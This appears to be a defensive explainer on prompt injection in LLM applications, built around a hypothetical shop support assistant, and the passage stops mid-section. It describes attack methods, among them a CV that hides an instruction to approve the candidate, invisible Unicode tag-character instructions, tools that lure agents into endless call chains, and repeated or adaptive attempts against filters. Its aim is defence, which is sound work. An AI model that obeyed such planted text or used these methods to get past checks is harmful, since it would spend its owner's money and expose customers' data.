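# Input Validation, Redesign or Monitoring: Sorting the Security Risks of Systems Built on Language Models

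## What are the options for treating a risk, and why do language models complicate the choice?

A large language model is a program that predicts what follows a stretch of text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build these models into search engines, office software, coding tools and customer service, where much of the text the model receives comes from strangers, some of whom will try to make the system act against its owner's interests. For each risk, developers can check the input before the model sees it, change the design so that a bad input cannot do much damage, or accept the risk and monitor for problems. Engineers have been making this choice for ordinary software for decades. Much of what they learned applies to language models, but one important part does not, because of how applications assemble their prompts.

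### From prompt to action

The prompt is all the text an application sends to the model for one response. The developer writes part of it in advance, setting out the task, the tone and what the model must not do. At run time the application adds the user's message, any documents it has fetched, and any output from other programs. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the simplest case as F(p‖d), meaning that the model F runs on the developer's prompt p with the data d appended. Appending d does not prevent it from containing instructions of its own.

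In current systems, a developer usually sends a chat model a list of messages, each with a role such as "system", "user" or "tool". Software then converts the list into one long run of tokens, with special markers where each role begins. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Instructions from some roles are supposed to take priority over others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level. OpenAI instructs the model to follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict, but whether it does so in a given case depends on the model.

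A model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools that let it act, for example by sending email or changing records. The software that connects them is called the harness, and it works in a loop. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt, and the model writes a request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as an order number. The harness then runs the tool as ordinary code, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer. Every tool result therefore becomes more text for the model to read. Each request also passes through the harness before the tool runs, so developers can check it there. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry paper, calls the harness "a natural control point" for this reason. Such a check can be a deterministic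 control, meaning that ordinary software enforces it and the model cannot change the decision.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop's support assistant reads 10,000 customer messages and attachments a day, mostly emails with photographs of damaged goods, receipts and the occasional PDF. Its prompt contains the shop's instructions, the refund policy, the customer's message and attachments, and the order record. Its three tools look up orders, send replies and issue refunds of up to $200. In the first version, the assistant runs under a single account that can open any order in the database, and it can email any address and issue refunds without staff approval. Sending a reply and issuing a refund are consequential actions because the first sends information outside the system and the second spends money.

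Anyone with an email address can add text to this prompt, so the customer's message is untrusted content, meaning text that someone without the user's authority could have written or altered. Here the relevant authority is the shop's, because the assistant works for the shop. Attachments are also untrusted, as are parts of the order record that look like the shop's own data, such as a delivery note the customer typed at checkout.

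### Four treatments, three choices

The four usual options for treating a risk are to reduce it, accept it, avoid it or pass it on. The UK Government's *Responding to and mitigating security risks* calls these treat, tolerate, terminate and transfer. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the US standards agency's voluntary framework, which is now under revision, lists them as mitigating, accepting, avoiding and transferring.

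The shop could avoid the risk of fraudulent refunds by removing the refund tool. The UK guidance reserves this option for high risks that no available measure suits, and warns that the service may lose some features. The shop could also transfer the risk through a contract that makes its software supplier pay for wrongful refunds. The guidance considers transfer "often an unsuitable solution" because it shifts the financial loss without reducing the danger. Accepting a risk makes sense when its likelihood and impact are both low, particularly if the remedy would cost more than the harm, but the organisation has to keep reviewing the decision as circumstances change.

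Input validation and redesign both reduce risk. Validation, which covers any check on content before a model or tool uses it, mostly lowers the likelihood that an attack gets through. Redesign mostly limits what an attack can achieve. It becomes avoidance if, for example, a shop removes its refund tool entirely instead of limiting it to drafting refunds for a clerk. Monitoring accompanies the decision to accept a risk. A log does not stop a fraudulent refund, but staff may be able to use it to reverse the payment or notice later fraud. The shop needs some monitoring whatever else it does, since the UK guidance holds that some residual risk always remains after controls are in place. NIST likewise asks organisations to document this residual risk and plan for monitoring after deployment.

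A single risk often has several controls. To guard against fraudulent refunds, the shop might limit attachment types, screen messages for suspicious content, cap each refund at $200 and have someone read the refund log every evening. To sort the risk, the shop identifies the control whose failure would let through a loss it could not afford. If missing one suspicious message during screening would cause such a loss, the shop is relying on input validation, even if it also keeps logs.

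Validation takes two forms. A rule check is a fixed test of an input's form or value, such as whether a file is a PDF, or whether an order number has the right number of digits and matches one of the customer's orders. It gives the same result every time, and a developer can work out in advance what it will let through. A classifier filter is a model that labels an input or output as harmful or harmless based on its meaning. It can flag attacks that no rule covers, but it also misses some attacks and flags some honest customers. How often it makes these errors depends heavily on who is attacking.

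A rule check can fully verify a message's form, but it can't determine how the message will affect a model that reads it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that even valid inputs "may carry adversarial instructions in their content or formatting". For example, a complaint about a cracked teapot can have the right length and file type and a real order number, and still contain a paragraph of instructions to the assistant.

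### How SQL injection got its cure

Such a paragraph is a prompt injection, which is content that makes a model act against the wishes of the system's developer or user. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that a sentence submitted for translation could get GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write something else instead of translating it. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and pointed out that this was a security problem for anyone building software by joining strings into prompts.

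An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system as its user, and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They wrote that people had until then assumed the attacker was the user. The teapot complaint is indirect, because the assistant reads it as part of the shop's work. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden. It overlaps with direct injection, but the shop's larger worry is that a stranger's email could get the assistant to spend the shop's money.

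Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older problem in database software. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program inserts a visitor's input directly into an SQL command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL where a name belongs, the database runs it as part of the command.

The fix is the parameterised query. The program first sends the database the complete command, with a placeholder for the name, and then supplies the name separately, when the command's structure is already fixed. OWASP, which publishes security guidance for developers, says in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* that "the database will always distinguish between code and data", whatever the visitor types. If someone enters a fragment of SQL, the database searches for a customer with that fragment as their name. This works without anyone having to recognise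 the attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that the remedy came from fixing the structure of the query, after better detection of malicious queries had not solved the problem. OWASP still recommends input validation as a secondary defence. It becomes the main defence only where placeholders do not work, such as for the names of tables and columns.

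A known fix reduces a risk only where developers apply it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes SQL injection as now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* still ranks it second, up from third the year before, probably because the list covers software in general rather than just websites. A developer who finds an SQL injection flaw today nevertheless knows how to fix it.

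### Why prompt injection may not have one

Willison at first hoped for the same remedy, an interface that takes instructions and data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had such an interface, and injections placed in its data field still worked. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

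The NCSC post explains why with the example of a recruitment system. The application instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV as data. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application for interview. A recruiter skimming the page sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives both sets of instructions in the same prompt and may follow the candidate's.

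A placeholder works for a database because the database can store a name without understanding it, whereas the recruiting model has to understand the CV to score it. The reading that picks out the candidate's qualifications also picks up the candidate's command. According to the post, a model does not process instructions and data separately, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark the data sections, or try to detect attacks, some of which, according to the post, should make injection harder. But these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. The post concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

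That argument is based on how the models work, and later research supports it in two ways. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how several models internally represent the source of a piece of text. They trained simple detectors on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that the detectors could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the detectors on a conversation about gardening in which every line carried the user's label. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning at 85% and as user text at 2%, so style outweighed the label. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where confusion about roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This correlation does not prove that such confusion explains every injection,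 but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that role labels work as a security barrier.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue the point mathematically. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of these internal representations and must decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, ranges from 0, when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations, to 1, when the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the observer is wrong 5% of the time. The error is zero only when TV is exactly 1, but the raw vectors always overlap because a word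 like "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it.

The proof has two limitations. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, the overlap for representations deeper in the network, which take context into account. Also, an error above zero could still be very small. The result rules out a perfect guarantee from inside the model, but it does not apply to designs that enforce the separation by other means, such as an external policy engine (a separate program that decides whether a tool may run).

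Practitioners had reached a similar conclusion by mid-2026. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering but not "a hard security boundary". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" at a London trade conference in June.

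### The confused deputy

The NCSC post suggests that prompt injection may be better classed as a confused deputy problem than as a relative of SQL injection. In a confused deputy attack, someone tricks a program that has more privileges than they do into using those privileges on their behalf.

The name "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it would also write debugging output to any file a customer named. The company's billing records were in that same directory. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Each line of the code was correct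 when written, but the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the customer's own output file, and the compiler uses only that one. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it and so cannot give one to the compiler.

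The shop's assistant is a deputy of this sort. It has the shop's authority to issue refunds and open any order, and it takes requests from customers who have neither power. Programmers could fix the compiler by rewriting it to specify which of its two authorities it was using each time it opened a file. In the assistant, both authorities arrive as text in one prompt, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. This is why the post calls it "inherently confusable", and rewriting the prompt will not remove the confusion. The post advises planning for a successful injection as if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools, and not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

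The shop can still apply Hardy's idea outside the model by changing the lookup tool. While the assistant is handling a customer's email, the tool would open only the orders of the account that the shop's login system has verified. The model would be just as easy to confuse, but a stranger could no longer use an email to get another customer's address through that tool.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would solve only part of the shop's problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that false data can influence an agent that follows no outside instructions, for example by changing the arguments it passes to a tool. If a customer sends a photograph of somebody else's broken teapot, the photograph contains no instructions, but the assistant treats it as evidence, as it is meant to, and pays the refund.

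## When is input validation enough on its own?

No check on form will catch a photograph of somebody else's teapot. But some of what reaches the shop's assistant is harmful because of its form, such as a 900-page PDF, a program file attached in place of a photograph, or a refund request for minus forty dollars. A rule check can deal with inputs like these by itself. It is enough on its own when five conditions hold:

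1. A fixed rule can recognise the bad input without interpreting it. Counting tokens or comparing a number with a limit qualifies. If telling good from bad means understanding the text, the shop needs a classifier filter instead.
2. The rule leaves legitimate use intact. If the shop rejected every email containing a web link, it would stop some attacks, but it would also turn away customers who paste a link to the teapot they ordered. A rule like that soon collects exceptions, and attackers can use the exceptions too.
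3. Every route into the component passes the check. The model reads customers' messages, but it also reads attachments, order records, tool results and, if the shop ever adds a memory, notes from earlier conversations. An attacker needs only one route without a check.
4. The checker and the component read the input the same way. Otherwise the checker approves one thing and the component acts on another.
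5. A miss costs little. When validation is the only control, nothing else stops the loss. The relevant cost is the loss from one miss multiplied by the number of times an attacker can repeat it before someone notices.

The last condition matters even for simple rules, because programmers get them wrong. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 446 security advisories that OpenClaw's maintainers published within three and a half months. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on its owner's computer with access to files, the browser and the command line. Some of the advisories reported flaws that ordinary rule checks are meant to prevent: 31 were for flaws that let a file path escape its intended folder, 30 for flaws that let outside text into a system command, and 17 for flaws that let someone exhaust the machine's resources.

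A complaint with instructions buried in it fails the first condition. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, notes that the line between malicious and legitimate input is "often blurry" and rates input validation low to medium for security, though cheap and easy to live with. That rating covers validation as a defence against prompt injection. Narrower risks do better:

| Risk to the shop | Fixed rule? | Honest use intact? | Every route? | Same reading? | Cheap miss? | Enough alone? |
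|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized input that runs up cost | Yes | Yes, with a generous limit | Yes, if the harness measures the whole prompt | Yes, with the model's own token counter | Yes, with a daily cap | Yes |
| Disallowed file type | Yes | Yes | Yes, if all uploads share one gate | Only if the check covers content as well as name | Usually | Yes, for the type |
| Malformed refund request | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only the harness can run the tool | Yes, after conversion to a number | Up to $200 a time | Yes, for the form |
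| Invisible characters | Yes | Nearly | Only if it covers attachments and stored text | Only with repeated passes | Yes | For this channel only |
| Card numbers in messages | Partly | Mostly | No | No | Depends on the logs | No |

### A limit on cost

OWASP calls the first risk unbounded consumption. SC World reports that OWASP ranks it sixth in its 2026 list of the main risks to language-model applications. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) describes a variant called "denial of wallet", in which an attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up the victim's bill. It recommends limits on input size, along with per-user quotas and timeouts.

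The most the shop can spend is the maximum tokens per request, times the price, times the number of requests it permits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose the shop uses it and limits each call to 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. One call then costs at most

10,000 × $8/1,000,000 + 1,000 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.08 + $0.04 = $0.12.

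If the harness allows five calls per message and 12,000 messages a day, a little above normal traffic, the maximum daily cost is $0.12 × 5 × 12,000 = $7,200. A normal day of 10,000 messages, each taking three calls of 2,000 tokens in and 200 out, costs $720. The owner can decide whether one day at ten times the usual cost is acceptable and, if it isn't, lower one of the limits.

Only the first of these limits checks an input's size. The others count requests, and without them the size check does not bound the bill. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) capped each model response at 16,384 tokens and then had a malicious tool draw agents into long chains of calls. A chain of n calls can use n times the cap, so total output has no ceiling unless something also limits n. On one benchmark, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, a factor of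 658. On another, Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 260 tokens to 81,830. At Fable's output price, that would be an increase from about one cent to $3.27. The Llama agent still completed 96.2% of its tasks under attack, against 98.1% normally, so a manager who looked only at the answers would have seen little wrong.

In those tests the attacker controlled a tool, whereas the shop wrote all three of its own. A customer therefore has less control than that attacker did, but a programming mistake can also make an agent loop. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends cumulative limits across a chain of tool calls for this reason. The harness has to apply them before each call. Microsoft points out that a monthly budget on the account comes too late, because it acts on a total that is known only after the expensive run has finished.

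A customer's email, three attachments and an order record can each be under the 10,000-token limit but exceed it together. For this reason, MITRE's *CWE-20*, the entry for improper input validation in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises validating after the program has combined its sources. The shop's harness should therefore count the tokens in the assembled prompt, and count them again whenever a tool result makes it longer. It should use the model's own method of splitting text into tokens, because the number of characters per token varies with the language and the content.

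The cap limits how much money the shop can lose, but an attacker can still disrupt its service. Someone who sends 12,000 junk messages early in the morning uses up the day's allowance, and real customers have to wait. A limit of 20 messages per sender keeps what the shop spends on any one address to $12 a day. But email addresses are free, so the shop still needs the overall cap, and a queue where staff can pick up messages the assistant has not processed.

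### Why allow-lists beat deny-lists

A validation rule can be an allow list, which accepts only what it lists, or a deny list, which rejects only what it lists. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, shows both versions of a check that a number lies between 0 and 10. The allow list accepts the input if it is at least 0 and at most 10, and the deny list rejects it if it is below 0 or above 10. Both give the right answer for every ordinary number.

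The two versions treat the word "teapot" differently. In JavaScript, the language of MDN's example, any comparison between that word and a number is false. The allow-list version rejects "teapot" because it is not at least 0, while the deny-list version accepts it because it is neither below 0 nor above 10. MDN prefers allow-lists because they reject, by default, values the author never considered, and attackers look for those values.

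MITRE gives the same advice under the name "accept known good". It warns that a deny-list, a list of bad inputs, will probably miss at least one, especially once the code around it changes. It still considers deny-lists useful for detecting possible attacks and rejecting badly malformed input. The shop could keep one to flag possible attacks, provided nothing depends on the list being complete.

Incomplete deny-lists, which account for 16 of the OpenClaw advisories, are also hard to find by inspection. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own detection rules for two code scanners, which then flagged 66% and 77% of all the advisories but only 38% and 50% of the incomplete deny-lists. The faulty code looks the same as correct code, so a reviewer has to know what the list should have contained to see the fault.

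A list of blocked phrases can never cover every prompt injection, because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. For this reason, David C describes blocking phrases from known attacks as a technique "to be wary of". An allow-list does not help either, because the shop cannot list every acceptable complaint about a teapot. It works only when someone can write down or define the set of good values, which is why it suits file types, order numbers and amounts but not the body of an email.

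Allow-lists also fail when nobody maintains them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that an incomplete or outdated allow-list may give an agent more access than its owner intended. If the shop lets the assistant write to a courier's address and then changes courier, the old address has to come off the list.

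File types are easy to restrict with an allow-list. The shop needs photographs and PDFs, so it accepts three or four formats and refuses all others, including unfamiliar ones. MDN also recommends limiting the size of uploads and giving each saved file a new name, since the sender chose the original name and it may be malicious. These checks don't cover the contents of a permitted file. A genuine PDF can exploit a bug in the software that opens it, or contain a paragraph addressed to the assistant.

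### When the checker and the model read differently

A file called receipt.pdf may not be a PDF. If the shop checks only the name, but the program that opens the file goes by its contents, the check doesn't test what the program uses. MITRE's list of properties to validate therefore includes a file's declared and actual type and size, and whether they agree.

Text has the same problem, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows one visible string to have several representations. A Java coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University requires programmers to normalise untrusted text (convert it to one standard form) before validating it. In a file path, two full stops mean "the folder above", so programs often reject file names that contain them. OpenSSF's *Normalize/canonicalize strings before validating them to prevent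 risky strings such as ../../../../passwd* gives the example of the "one dot leader", a different character that normalisation turns into a full stop. A program that validates first and normalises afterwards will approve a name written with one dot leaders and then convert it into a string that its own rule forbids.

MITRE adds that a program should not decode the same input twice, because the second pass can reintroduce dangerous content after the check. One remedy is to keep normalising until the text stops changing, though this may alter some legitimate input.

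With language models, the mismatch can also be between the model and a human reader. Unicode contains a block of "tag" characters that are invisible but correspond to ordinary letters, so an email can carry text that a model can read and a person can't see. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models, all since superseded, on trivia questions that contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves used tag characters and a second invisible encoding. When the models had no tools and no hint that anything was hidden, they followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, they followed it 0 to 11% of the time. The most susceptible combinations reached 98 to 100%, but only when the prompt also explained the encoding. The shop's assistant cannot run code, and a stranger's email cannot change the developer's part of the prompt, so its situation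 is closest to the 1.1% case.

A rule check is well suited to removing Unicode tag characters, since they occupy a fixed range of numbers, but a single pass can miss some. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a commonly recommended Java filter that goes through the text once and deletes each tag character it finds. Java stores each tag character as two halves, so a deletion can bring two stray halves together and create a new tag character that the filter has already gone past. AWS's version repeats the pass until nothing changes and also deletes stray halves, partly because some models can reassemble them.

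Filtering out tag characters affects honest customers very little. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales use these characters, so the model receives a plain black flag instead. Graves warns that a broader rule deleting every zero-width character would do more harm, breaking some Indian scripts and many emoji, and recommends targeting the specific patterns that the encodings use.

Stripping invisible characters helps the shop less than it might expect, because an instruction in plain English works without them. Hiding the text helps an attacker mainly where a person or a filter would otherwise have noticed it, and nobody at the shop reads the emails before the assistant does. Stripping closes one channel with little effort, and AWS recommends keeping other injection defences alongside it.

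Card numbers are a harder case, although usually nobody is attacking. Customers sometimes paste a card number into an email, and the shop would rather not pass it to a model supplier or keep it in a log. Software can remove spaces and hyphens, then look for runs of digits of the right length. The last digit of a card number is a checksum, so the software can discard about nine in ten strings that merely look like card numbers. Okta's *Sanitize Inputs* shows the same removal step for phone numbers, where keeping only the digits reduces several ways of writing a number to one.

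The pattern will catch most card numbers that people paste. It will miss a number written out in words, split between two emails, or shown in a photograph of the card, where the model can read the digits but the checker cannot. A courier's tracking number will occasionally have the right length and a valid checksum, and the assistant will lose a detail it needed. This may be good enough if the aim is to keep most accidental disclosures out of a log that few people can open, but not if the shop has promised that no card number will ever reach the model.

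### Checking what the model sends to its tools

When the model outputs a refund request, the harness passes it to the refund tool, so the model's output becomes the tool's input. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025) advises developers to treat the model "as any other user" and validate its responses before other software acts on them. Otherwise, familiar vulnerabilities return. For example, a program is open to SQL injection if it runs model-written database queries without parameterising them.

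Checks at this point are often stronger than checks on the prompt. A customer's email can contain almost anything, but a refund request has two fields, an order number and an amount, and a programmer can define the acceptable values of both. An injected instruction might arrive in an email, a PDF or a delivery note typed at checkout months ago, but it can move the shop's money only through the refund tool. If only the harness can run that tool, one check covers all of these routes and any that nobody thought of.

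Suppose a customer paid $45 for the teapot. The harness receives the model's request and applies four rules:

1. The order number must match an order in the database.
2. The amount must convert to a number. MITRE recommends converting a value to its proper type before testing anything else about it.
3. The number must be greater than 0 and no more than $200.
4. It must be no more than the order total, less any refunds already paid on that order.

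A request for $450, perhaps from a misplaced decimal point, exceeds the $200 limit and fails. A request for $145 is within that limit but fails because it exceeds the $45 order total. A request for $45 passes, but a second request for $45 on the same order fails because nothing remains to refund. The harness has to take the order total from the database. If it accepted a total from the model, someone who influenced the model could set both the refund amount and the total it is checked against.

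Developers can write the rules on type and range in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what structured data must look like, and have the harness apply them. The comparison with the order total requires a database lookup, so it takes a few lines of code.

The reply tool is harder to check. The harness can require the recipient's address to match the one on the order, which prevents the assistant from writing to strangers. But the body is free text, and a rule can't check it any better than it can check the customer's complaint.

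Input validation has limits even for narrow fields, because a value can be well formed and still unauthorised. An order number that belongs to somebody else will pass any format check. Authorisation bypass was by far the largest class among the OpenClaw advisories, with 77 of the 446. Zhang and colleagues stress that the software around the model must still confine well-formed operations.

ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical support agent that looks up customers' accounts. An attacker compromises a scheduling component connected to the agent. Because the agent relies on stored permissions instead of verifying each request, the attacker can reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Every account number and amount involved could pass a check on type and range, so preventing the fraud takes an authorisation check on each request, such as one that limits the lookup tool to the verified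 customer's own orders.

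## How much protection does a filter that judges meaning give?

A rule check can't find instructions hidden in a complaint about a broken teapot, so the shop needs a classifier filter. The better filters stop most of the attacks in published test sets, but an attacker who can send unlimited emails has time to find what a filter misses.

### Training, placement and threshold

Developers build a filter by collecting examples of harmful and harmless text, labelling them, and training a model to predict the labels. Most filters for prompt injection are small, so they can read everything the main model reads without adding much cost. Finding enough good examples is difficult. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one solution, in which developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and use it to generate synthetic training examples. They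 add variations on these examples, as well as a large pool of harmless text to reduce false positives. When a new threat appears, they can amend the constitution and generate more data.

A filter can check the user's message before the model reads it, the results that tools return, or the model's answer before anyone receives it. The shop would want a filter on incoming emails and the text of attachments, and possibly another on outgoing replies. The second filter could catch an attack that the first missed, for example when a reply contains another customer's address.

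The filter gives each text a score, and developers choose the threshold above which the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more honest messages. Anthropic describes this choice for the filters that stop people from using its Claude Fable 5 model for cyberattacks. A request must "look very clearly safe" to pass, so the filters also block a band of mostly harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin may be sensible when a missed request could help someone break into a hospital's network. The shop can lose at most $200 on a wrongful refund, while each false positive keeps a customer with a broken teapot waiting.

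### Ten attacks among 10,000 messages

Suppose that 10 of the shop's 10,000 daily messages are attacks, and that its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. On an average day it flags

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 attacks, and 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 honest messages.

Only 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9), or about 9%, of the flagged messages are attacks.

Attacks make up a small share of flagged messages because honest messages outnumber them 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest messages produces far more flags than the attacks do. A filter that caught every attack would raise that share only to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. If the shop rejects flagged messages outright, about 100 honest customers a day get no answer. If clerks read them instead, at two minutes each, they spend more than three and a half hours a day doing so. An attack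 still gets past the filter about every other day.

Few real filters do as well as this imaginary one. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen filters on three public test sets. AgentDojo contains agent tasks such as banking and office work, τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, Liu ran the correct tool calls without a language model, so the clean results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in the same data. The table shows five of the filters. In the last three columns, each filter's threshold is set to allow 1% false positives.

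| Filter | Harmless τ-bench results flagged at default threshold | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 15.2% | 72.2% | 4.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

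On the customer-service data, two of the fifteen filters caught at least 95% of attacks, but none did on AgentDojo. A filter's rank on one set was a poor guide to its rank on another. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, which probably explains why it caught 95.1% of attacks there. Horizon-Labs's filter shares no training data with the three sets, but its developers trained it on agent-style text, and it did best on both agent sets.

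A filter can also work well on ordinary prose but badly on database records. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of the harmless τ-bench results. The shop's assistant reads emails and order records, so the shop should test a filter on a sample of both before relying on it. If the shop tests with known attacks, as Liu did, it will probably still overestimate the protection. Liu treats the catch rates as upper bounds because an attacker who studied a particular filter would get more attacks past it.

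### Ranking instructions and marking text

Developers can also make the main model harder to fool. OpenAI's chain of command gives text from the system, the developer, the user and tools descending priority. In instruction-hierarchy training, developers show the model many conflicts between these levels and reward it for obeying the higher one. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the goal formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. For each level i, from the highest down, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that its instructions allow. Then

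Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if those two sets have a response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The model should therefore follow a lower-level instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher one. If a customer asks for a reply in French, only French replies remain acceptable. If a customer asks for a list of other people's orders, which the shop's prompt forbids, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the request.

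This definition doesn't cover an instruction in a delivery note to refund $45 if the shop's prompt merely tells the assistant that it may refund up to $200, because the two don't conflict. The shop has to add a rule that the instruction would break, for instance that only the refund policy can justify a refund, whatever the message or order record contains.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote the conflicting messages, tested them on the model in training and revised them. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, because the model could otherwise have earned its reward by refusing everything. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.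 The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, with its user preference score falling from 0.46 to 0.40.

A simpler measure is to edit the prompt so that the model can more easily tell trusted text from untrusted text. Spotlighting does this with special delimiters. Prompt sandwiching repeats the trusted request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to lose track of the request.

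Training and marking make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but it still might. They are probabilistic controls, like classifier filters, and the shop should judge all of them by how they perform against repeated attacks.

### Fifty tries

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each try has a 5% chance of passing, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is

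1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

The shop limits each sender to 20 messages a day, so 50 tries take three days from one email address or one day from three addresses.

Tries are independent when the result of one has no bearing on the next. Real tries often aren't independent, because many are alike and some targets are harder than others. For example, a filter that blocks an email will usually block an identical copy. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, independent tries would have a 99% chance of at least one success by the 25th. The measured chance of at least one success after 200 tries was 78.6%, and safeguards reduced it to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 tries succeeded.

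In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that an attacking model succeeded more often when it could see the result of each query before writing the next than when it made the same number of attempts, each from scratch. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

The true figure for the shop could therefore be above or below 92%, but a 5% miss rate is not small when attackers can keep trying with almost no effort. They can also tell whether a try worked by whether a refund arrives. An automatic reply saying that a security filter blocked the message would help them further by revealing which defence to work on. The shop can avoid this by sending everyone the same neutral acknowledgement.

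### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker instead knows or learns the defence and adjusts the attack to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used automated search, models that learned to attack by trial and error, and an online competition with more than 500 people. They released the work in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, in 2026.

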